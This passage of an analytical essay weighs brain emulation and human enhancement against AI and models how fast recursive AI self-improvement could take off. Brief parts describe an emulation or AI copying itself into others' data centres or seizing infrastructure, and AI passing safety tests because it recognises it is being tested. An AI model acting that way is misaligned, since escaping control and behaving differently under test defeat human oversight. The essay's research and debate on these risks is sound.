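and *e* itself rises as *s* does, because research makes emulations more efficient.

For a hypothetical example, suppose a project has used 20,000 researcher-years when it obtains enough hardware to run a million emulations at normal speed. Even with no gain in efficiency, they would do another 20,000 researcher-years of work in about a week. Now suppose that discoveries keep getting harder, so that *s* has to quadruple every time *e* doubles. The first doubling of efficiency takes 15 days, the second 29, the third 58 and the fourth 117. After these four doublings, which take about seven months in total, the same computers can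 run 16 million emulations. If the project had started with hardware for only a thousand emulations, the same progress would have taken 600 years.

Shulman wrote that enough extra hardware would turn fading progress into an explosion. His equation doesn't quite support this, because with *h* fixed, more hardware speeds up progress along the same curve without changing its shape. Whether the curve bends upwards depends on how *e* responds to *s*. But even if it bends downwards, a great deal of progress can happen in a few months if it starts fast enough.

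Shulman thought a government could supply the hardware by handing over much of a country's computing capacity. A private firm could have its emulations write music, games and books, sell them online without revealing who made them, and rent computers with the proceeds. It might also make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

Hanson, who doubted hard takeoffs in general, agreed that emulations would make the whole economy grow much faster and would soon dominate it, but he did not think one project would keep the gains. The first firm to make emulations cheap would want to sell them, customers and regulators might take months or years to accept them, and information would leak to competitors in the meantime. He argued that humans got far ahead of chimpanzees mainly because chimpanzees could not copy what humans had worked out, whereas a rival firm could copy what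 the first firm had worked out.

He also accused Shulman of an economic mistake. If customers would pay $200 an hour for an emulated engineer, a firm that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up $200 an hour, however little the engineer costs to run. The leading firm would be rich, but anyone else with money could pay for research on the same terms. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could raise the money from investors.

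Shulman replied that only the leader would know how to make cheap emulations, and that selling them would give the secret away. The leader might earn far more by keeping the technology to itself for a while and improving it. Investors would count on courts to enforce their contracts, but the courts might no longer have any power over the winner.

Hanson's argument works well for companies that compete for profit under secure laws, but it is much weaker for governments, which don't weigh military research against the rent they could earn by doing something else. Shulman thought any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would nationalise the firm. A state with a national data centre full of copies of a few loyal experts, some operating military robots, might become safe from rebellion at home and then disarm everyone else.

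Hanson compared this to a "crazy paranoid rant". He pointed out that war is rare and that a cheaper kind of worker, unlike a nuclear missile, has uses besides war. He added that people who assume everyone else is preparing for total war will prepare for it themselves. Shulman denied thinking that peace was impossible. He wanted treaties backed by inspection, because the alternative was to trust the motives of whoever was ahead.

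AI has since provided a partial test. Governments have left the leading AI companies in private hands, even though AI now writes most of those companies' code, and open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Both facts support Hanson's view. But Shulman predicted what governments would do once AI no longer needed human researchers, and current AI still needs them.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, answered that the main way to make the arrival of emulation safer is for it to happen soon, while computers are still slow. Miller had described how a gradual start might go: the first emulation runs at a tenth of human speed on billions of dollars' worth of rented hardware, and everyone has years to get used to the idea. He did not find this reassuring, because he expected governments to spend those years racing. If scanning lags behind computing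 instead, the first successful scan could lead almost at once to millions of fast copies.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that much depends on computer security. If owners can keep control of their machines, emulations would have to buy or rent computing time, and the technology would be comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, an emulation could break into other people's data centres and run many copies of itself there. They leaned towards the first possibility, so they tentatively recommended developing emulation in the open. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 makes their optimism harder to share, though better AI may also help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems.

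### The state of brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a shortage of computing power, or of money for large scanning facilities, was most likely to hold back emulation. Supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ calculations a second in 2022, which by their estimate is enough for the simpler kind of human emulation. No one has yet emulated a human brain, because nobody has the data to do it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier.

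The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how large that barrier is. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical 2026 memo, the most advanced simulation of the worm can reproduce its basic movements but cannot learn and does not represent any individual worm.

Researchers have made progress with larger brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly, and scans of whole zebrafish larvae in which researchers are now correcting the computer's tracing errors. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100. Researchers can record roughly a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* claims that researchers are now collecting enough data to emulate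 animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as the fly and the young zebrafish.

However, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. No method can yet record every signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal. No one knows which biological details matter, so a team might destroy a human brain in the process of scanning it, then find that the scan had missed something essential.

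The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At $100 each, mapping them would cost $8.6 trillion, and even at $1 each it would cost $86 billion. A mouse has only 70 million neurons, but Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that photographing its wiring would cost $200–300 million and having people check it would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software should make the checking much cheaper. Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation might arrive in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years.

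Advanced AI could speed this up, though probably not enough to put emulation first. The 2026 memo breaks the remaining work into steps that even a superintelligence might struggle to speed up. Learning the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, since neurons grown in a dish need time to mature. Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. If the steps must be done in sequence, they would take 7 to 20 months in total. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would end before the first person had been scanned.

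The hardware needed to run emulations would also limit the kind of takeoff Shulman described. The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (powerful AI chips released in 2022), cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and think at most about five times as fast as a person. A company with a million of these chips could run 25 to 100 emulations. At that speed, a hundred emulations would do 500 researcher-years of work a year, so the project in the example above would need 40 years, rather than a week, to double its 20,000 researcher-years.

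But those are the costs on present hardware. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, an hour of emulation would cost about $80 to $310 after twenty years, close to what a skilled professional charges. An emulation that arrived in the late 2040s might therefore be cheap enough to copy in large numbers almost from the start, which is the late, sudden arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg warned about.

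The memo therefore concludes that emulation is a poor investment for anyone worried about AI, unless a global moratorium on AI gives it time to mature. Other critics think the research is harmful because it might reveal how to build brain-like AI before anyone has emulated a person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes this view, while Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Anders Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene did not think the research would inevitably help AI in this way.

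### Making people more intelligent

Embryo selection is the only form of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. Doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory, take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. A computer adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, and the parents choose the embryo with the best score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated the largest IQ gains that embryo selection could bring. They assumed that predicted IQ among one couple's embryos has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The expected gain is 7.5 points multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo typically exceeds the average. That number rises slowly as the number of embryos grows.

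| Method | Largest expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | up to 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | up to 130 |

These are upper limits, because they assume scores that capture all the relevant genetic differences. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that using the scores then available to choose among ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points. Scores have improved since, and by 2025 American companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were offering parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence.

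A small gain in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If everyone in a population gained 11.5 points, more than nine times as many people would score above 145. But only about one American baby in forty is conceived through IVF, so embryo selection would take a long time to raise the average of a whole country.

Repeated selection is much more powerful than selecting once, because each new combination of parents' genes produces more variation to choose from. Picking the best of 100,000 embryos once would add only about 33 IQ points. In iterated selection, scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and choose again without waiting for a child to be born. Laboratories have made working eggs from mouse stem cells, but not from human ones. Katsuhiko Hayashi, a leader in this work, said in 2025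 that viable human sperm or eggs made this way might be about seven years away.

Suppose the technique works in 2033 and scientists fit ten rounds into the next few years, so that the first children are born in 2037. Those children might begin research around 2060, and if they improved the technique, the children they designed would begin research after 2080. The same ordinary scientists carry out all ten rounds, so the rounds do not shorten this cycle, and a cycle of twenty years or more makes a takeoff in days impossible.

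Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait. Two pseudonymous writers on LessWrong, GeneSmith and kman, argued in 2023 that it might raise adult intelligence significantly. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor that researchers had designed for his particular mutation in about six months. That editor had to correct one letter of DNA in his liver. Raising intelligence would probably take hundreds of changes in a large share of the brain's cells, and many of the relevant genes act while the brain is forming, so editing them in an adult would be too late. Even if it succeeded, each round of editing would take months to design and more months to see whether it had made the patients more intelligent or ill.

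Brain implants have so far restored lost abilities rather than adding new ones. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used an implant to help a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute by attempting to talk. Ordinary conversation runs at around 160 words a minute, so implants would have to improve greatly just to match normal speech.

Advocates of enhancing human intelligence know that it is slow. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who helped found the Berkeley Genomics Project, hopes that much more intelligent people could solve the problem of aligning AI. GeneSmith and kman turned to enhancing embryos in *How to Make Superbabies* (2025). Such plans depend on AI being delayed for decades, whether deliberately or by luck.

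Medical bodies have other objections. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that clinics should not yet offer embryo selection based on such scores. In May 2025, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on editing genes that children would inherit. They were mainly concerned about safety, and an error in an inherited gene could pass to later generations. Selecting strongly for one trait can also change others. For example, some genetic variants are associated with both longer schooling and a higher risk of bipolar disorder.

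### Whether the values would last

The case for human minds depends on human values surviving the change. They probably would in enhanced people, at least as well as they survive in anyone else. Enhanced children would grow up in families, among other enhanced people and many more unenhanced ones, and a cruel one would face the same police and courts as any other cruel person. They might form a ruling class over several generations, but other people could watch it happen. However, intelligence does not make people kind, and a more intelligent person who wants to build dangerous AI will do it sooner.

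Emulations are a harder case. A good scan would capture a person's values on the day of the scan, but those values would later depend on how the emulation learned and changed. According to the memo, these slow changes are the most difficult part of the brain to model. Antidepressants, lost sleep and small genetic differences affect them in living people. If the rules for these changes were slightly wrong, an emulation might start as a recognisable person but develop a different temperament and different emotional reactions, as someone does after years on a drug.

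Speed makes this worse, because an emulation that ran a thousand times as fast as a person would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, and no human mind has lasted much more than a century. Yudkowsky, joining the 2008 exchange, imagined many clever people who "seemed nice at first all slowly going insane in the same way". Emulations could all fail together like this because they would be copies.

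Shulman proposed testing copies thoroughly, even to destruction, and regularly returning working copies to an earlier saved state. Resetting them would protect their values but also erase whatever they had learned since the save. A project would have to let some copies keep their experience and rely on older versions to judge newer ones that knew more. Humans who supervise a more capable AI have much the same difficulty.

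Competition could change the values of a population even if no individual emulation changed. If one emulated person is willing to be copied every month, another only every two months, and all their copies feel the same way, then after a year there would be 4,096 copies of the first and 64 of the second. Traits that make a mind willing to multiply, such as ambition or indifference to leisure, would come to dominate the population. A law limiting copying might prevent this, provided every country enforced it.

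It is an open question how loyal copies would be to one another. Hanson doubted that they would act together, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. If Hanson was right, one person's copies could not easily rule the world, though they might fight one another. They would be a new and alarming political force if Shulman was right. Dictators have always been restrained by their need for soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. A ruler who could fill every post with copies of one devoted follower would no longer face that restraint.

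Ordinary human values would not guarantee good treatment of ordinary humans either. Shulman argued that people often refrain from abusing outsiders because they profit from trading with them or taxing them. If emulations did all work more cheaply, a biological human's labour might not earn enough to buy food, and that reason for restraint would disappear. Biological humans who owned property might still be rich, but he pointed out that most genocides of the past century had involved the robbery and murder of a comparatively prosperous minority. Hanson thought it wrong to assume that a poor majority would immediately exterminate a rich few. Most unequal societies fit his view, but none has had a majority that thought thousands of times faster than its rich.

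In 2001, Yudkowsky considered whether an uploaded human, or a community of them, would be a safer first superintelligence than an AI. He answered that in an ideal world, a Friendly AI would be so clearly more trustworthy than any human that people would prefer it even if they had a working uploading machine. He had already argued that evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse power that an AI would not necessarily have.

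He suggested testing the AI's character in "wisdom tournaments". Programmers would take a version of the AI, shut down half its mind, feed it false information, add bugs and moral biases, and switch off its safeguards. If it still made the right decisions under conditions that even Gandhi could not have withstood, they could trust the AI.

This answer compares an excellent AI, which nobody in 2026 knows how to build, with the people we already have. An AI might also pass such a tournament because it realised that it was being tested. OpenAI's o3 recognised tests more often after training against secret rule-breaking. An emulation is software too, so programmers could put it through the same tournament. The main obstacle is that this would be torture if emulations can suffer.

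Yudkowsky also wrote that, in a less than ideal world, people might reasonably launch an AI that fell short of his standard. They could do so if the extra safety of waiting for an upload or a better AI was small compared with the risk of nanotechnological war, a plague or somebody else's unfriendly AI in the meantime. He now thinks the AI companies are nowhere near that standard, and he now favours making people more intelligent while AI development stops.

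## Whether any takeoff would be hard

Plans to make people more intelligent first would take decades, and the fear of unfriendly AI is strongest if people have at most a few days to correct a mistake. Whether there is time for those plans, and how strong that fear should be, depend on how fast AI would improve once it did its own research. In 2008 people argued about this mainly by analogy. Economists have since written the question as an equation, and AI companies have begun to publish some of the numbers that go into it.

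### The case for gradual progress

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky began with UberTool, a company Hanson imagined. It planned to invent tools that would help it invent better tools, and to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools sometimes improve one another in this way, but the burst of progress usually runs out quickly. Hanson counted no more than three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

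The nearest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference. A useful tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community that builds and uses such tools. If AI is the same, a secretive project would fall behind the outside world instead of overtaking it.

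This is an argument against a runaway leader, but Hanson does not rule out very fast growth shared across the economy. Christiano argued against an abrupt jump in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that before anyone can build an AI that transforms the world, somebody will be able to build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed it a great deal. People who expect a jump often point to the sudden rise of humans over other apes. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could greatly improve that ability. Engineers improve AI's useful abilities on purpose, so they would already have made the easy changes.

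Drexler, who had proposed molecular assemblers in the 1980s, doubted that a takeoff would come from a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a text or training another service. People could fully automate AI research by combining these services, without any one system rewriting itself to pursue its own goals. But the combined services might still improve very fast. Companies have also found it useful to build general agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so AI in 2026 is less divided into separate services than Drexler suggested.

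Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) collects several of the sceptics' arguments. Tomasik had leaned towards Yudkowsky's view until a friend pointed out how severely computing power limits human-level minds. Even a theoretically perfect algorithm would need vast hardware or many approximations to cope with the real world. He therefore expected small steps even from a secret government project. He also accepted J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to become a world power by improving itself in isolation would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, and would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it lacked.

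Bostrom had given reasons to expect a jump. He defines the speed of a takeoff as "optimisation power", the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. He suggested that a machine that learned to read properly might suddenly gain a great deal by absorbing the internet. Tomasik answered that humanity as a whole had already read most of the internet, because humans wrote it. Developers have since partly tested Bostrom's suggestion by training language models on much of the public web, and the models gained broad knowledge without taking off.

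Tomasik did not rule out a hard takeoff, and he did not think a soft one would be safe. A human-level AI that copied itself across the internet might be able to seize control of infrastructure without rapid self-improvement.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak. A mouse helps a programmer a little, but the programmer's brain does most of the inventing of the next tool, and the mouse doesn't change that brain. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the system that does the inventing. Yudkowsky wanted Hanson's list of things that let one competitor pull ahead to include "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further progress.

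He also thought evolution was evidence against the idea that each gain in intelligence must be much harder than the last. Natural selection turned the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees into modern humans within several million years, without needing a vastly larger population or a new method for the final steps.

His most general argument was that a process that reinforces itself should either die out or grow explosively, because a smooth, moderate rise would require just the right rate of diminishing returns. He compared self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, which started up in 1942. Each atom that split caused, on average, about 1.0006 others to split. The reaction therefore doubled in roughly 1,150 generations of about a tenth of a second each, or every two minutes. If the figure had been 0.9994, the reaction would have faded.

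Enrico Fermi's reactor shows how much can depend on a tiny difference near a threshold, but also that growth just above a threshold can be slow enough to control. His team let the reaction build up briefly and then shut it down.

### When a feedback loop accelerates

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the threshold for AI precisely. The threshold depends on elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. For example, if 1 per cent more researchers make 0.6 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.6.

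Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. A rise in *A* affects the pace of further discovery in two ways. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, and it makes AI more capable, so that AI contributes more to research. The strength of a loop with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up. The total is

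*E* = *a* + *b* × *c*,

where *a* is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the pace of discovery, *b* is the effect of AI's capability on that pace, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on capability. All three are elasticities.

Progress accelerates without extra chips or staff if *E* is greater than one. The growth rate of *A* is the pace of discovery divided by *A*, so it rises only if a 1 per cent increase in *A* raises the pace by more than 1 per cent. If *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 2, *E* is 0.8 and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *b* rises to 0.5, *E* becomes 1.2 and progress accelerates.

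Cunningham and colleagues point out that even fully automating research might not produce Good's intelligence explosion, because *E* could still be below one if ideas were getting harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* on its own is well below one, and companies have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady.

The next table shows what happens if *E* stays constant and the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

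| *E* | Length of each doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the one before | 11.2 years | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 5.8 years | 13.9 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 4.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 2.8 years | 3.3 years |

If the parameter is below one, efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If it is exactly one, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is 1.5 and the equation held forever, efficiency would double infinitely many times in less than three and a half years.

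Yudkowsky was right that the equation leaves almost no room between progress fading out and exploding, but only over the very long run. If *E* is between 0.9 and 1.1, ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take between seven and a half and fourteen years, which is too slow for a hard takeoff. Knowing that *E* has passed one is therefore not enough to predict a sudden explosion, which requires *E* to stay well above one.

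AI might speed up its own development only for a while. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power that process needs, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary speedup a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing software run faster, and less with inventing a new kind of model.

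They also distinguish a narrow acceleration from a broad one. AI might improve rapidly at the kind of optimisation that speeds up AI research, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, but slowly at work that can't be scored automatically. *E* could then be above one without AI soon overtaking people at everything.

### How much research AI already does

According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic calculated the second share by rating 378 categories of work, but has not published the categories or their ratings, so outsiders cannot check the result.

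Anthropic also compared its models' judgement with its researchers' in decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for models from 2025. An automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

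But models still fail at some research tasks, and writing code is only part of research. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55 per cent as long as before, so the researcher does less than twice as much work. A company could let AI write nearly all its code and still make only modestly more discoveries.

Survey estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times. People may be poor judges of their own productivity, however. In a 2025 trial, METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers.

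The trend is clearer than the level. METR also estimates AI's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This has recently doubled about every three to four months. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI could do research projects that take people several months. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative.

### Estimates of the returns to research

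To work out what full automation would do, Chan and colleagues suppose that the number of automated researchers grows in proportion to *A*. Their equation is then

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

Here *c* is a constant, λ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent is the *E* in the table. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is also when the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is above 1. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

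In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI, measuring research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range excludes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. At those values, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Software improvements now double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months, so the next nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

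The value of 1.40 for λ looks too high, because it would mean that twice as many researchers make discoveries more than two and a half times as fast. Economists usually assume that researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the 17 months become about 23.

Estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill's data come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, so they may have overestimated *r* by crediting researchers with progress that depended on better hardware. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which would make *r* too low. Economists have also tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

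Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's partly automated research has already passed the threshold, which they define as three numbers multiplied together exceeding one. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, which they put at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. The third is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort, and it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

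Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have to become about 15 per cent more productive at research just by switching from 4.7 to 4.8.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the average gain is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

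This is reasonable evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration over those months, but the margin depends on uncertain inputs. One estimate they cite puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year rather than threefold. The return to research would then be about 2.1, and the gain needed per point would fall to about 7 per cent, below the average gain of 9 per cent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than before, the return on it is lower and the threshold is higher. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points were probably worth more than the first.

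In models of this kind, enough weak researchers can usually replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates progress that makes AI capable of a larger share of research tasks from progress that lets it do more work with the same computing power on the tasks it already performs.

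An explosion requires AI to become cheaper to run and to take on new tasks, both fast enough. If AI cannot take on new tasks, the humans who do the remaining ones limit the overall pace. If it can but running it does not become cheaper, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work.

Tadepalli calculated separate returns for capability and efficiency, with 1 as the threshold. For capability, he combined the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's test tasks, and estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work humans still do. This gives a return of 3.45. For efficiency, he relied mainly on how fast the computing needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen, and got a return of only 1.07.

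He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence, and 49 per cent of them produced an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the disagreement between sources. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. An explosion with a return of 1.07 would also barely be an explosion, because in the long run of his model, doubling the total research ever done would make progress only about 5 per cent faster.

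### What could hold research back

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most serious limit. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A million automated researchers might have a million ideas a day but only enough chips to test a few hundred.

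More efficient algorithms do not necessarily solve this. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let developers train bigger models, which may require bigger experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody has established whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might improve these predictions.

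Past algorithmic progress may also have depended on larger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old models with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a gain in efficiency of nearly 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023. That gain is the product of a factor of about 2,700 from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training and a factor of only 2.6 from the rest. If companies stopped adding chips, similar changes might improve efficiency much less. But developers were building ever larger models throughout those years and had little reason to look for ideas that worked on a fixed amount of hardware, so their record is weak evidence of how many such ideas they could have found.

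Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, but data is a smaller problem for AI research than for many other subjects. In mathematics and programming, models can attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. An AI researcher can likewise change a training method and see whether the result improves, whereas an AI learning biology might have to wait for cells to grow.

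Tasks that resist automation could limit progress even if they were few. Suppose AI did 90 per cent of research tasks instantly and at no cost, and humans did the rest. If research needs every task in a fixed proportion, the same human staff could produce at most ten times as much as before. If researchers can partly make up for less of one task with more of another, the limit is higher. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli takes as his baseline, the limit would be about 370 times the previous output. Nobody has measured the degree of substitution for AI research, and the range he considers extends down to fixed proportions.

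Training runs also take time. The largest now last three months or more, so only about four can run back to back in a year. AI could get around this by improving an existing model without retraining it, or by using better algorithms to shorten the run. For example, an eightfold gain in efficiency could cut a 90-day run to about 11 days if the company used the whole gain to save time. But companies that want the best model would be tempted to use the gain to train a more capable one instead.

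Faster growth in computing power could relax several of these limits. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and this loop adds to the others. It is slower than they are, and local opposition can stop companies from building data centres. At least 20 American projects were cancelled for that reason in the first three months of 2026.

### How fast an explosion would be

None of these estimates describes a takeoff in hours. Even with AI research fully automated from the start, the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation take about 17 months. At today's pace they would take about 40 months, so the explosion would at first save less than two years.

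If the same equation continued to hold, the next ten doublings would take only about seven weeks, and the last of them about a day. All nineteen doublings would take about nineteen months and bring as much progress as seven years at today's pace. Whether that is a hard takeoff depends on when AI reaches human level during that period. Chan and colleagues think AI may well be able to automate AI research well before it can match people at everything else. If so, general human-level ability might arrive near the end of the nineteen months, when progress was already very fast, and the step from there to superintelligence might take only weeks.

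The equation is least reliable in those weeks because it ignores the minimum length that Ord expects each cycle of improvement to have. A company cannot double training efficiency every day if it needs a month to train the model that makes the next doubling possible. For a takeoff in days, AI would have to find very large improvements to itself that don't require a long training run or many large experiments. Nothing rules out such improvements, but none of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that they exist.

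Takeoff could also be faster than this estimate. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does with a few thousand human researchers. They calculate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power as current ones. A workforce of that size should shorten even the first doubling unless it runs out of computing power for experiments. This resembles the sudden multiplication of emulated engineers that Shulman described, but on hardware that companies already own.

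A takeoff over months is therefore a serious possibility, while one over hours or days would need some further mechanism. Respondents to a METR survey in August 2025 were more cautious. Experts gave a 20 per cent chance, and forecasters with strong track records an 8 per cent chance, that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware with algorithms, would triple by 2029. They answered before companies published most of the evidence on automated research.

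### Measurements that would settle the matter

A single measurement of *E* would not be enough to confirm or rule out an explosion. Ord points out that returns may be weak now and strong later, or the reverse, so measurements over a short stretch cannot settle the question unless one assumes the shape of the whole curve. All the available measurements are also rough, and near the threshold a small error could change the conclusion. Tracking how *E* changes as AI takes over more of the work would be more informative.

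The choice of measure can also mislead. An AI that made no mistakes on METR's kind of task would score an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn a new job or have an original idea.

Tadepalli found that the most useful number to know would be how fast the leading AI systems are becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. In his simulations, knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all his other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

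Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord would also have them report how long each improvement cycle takes, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A cycle that shrank from months to weeks would be a clearer warning of a hard takeoff than AI writing more code.

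Experiments could settle the dispute about computing power more directly. A company could randomly assign teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power for experiments, then compare what they discovered. If extra AI researchers achieved little without extra chips, a fast explosion through software alone would be very unlikely. Such a trial would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest first asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both.

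## Which technology should come first

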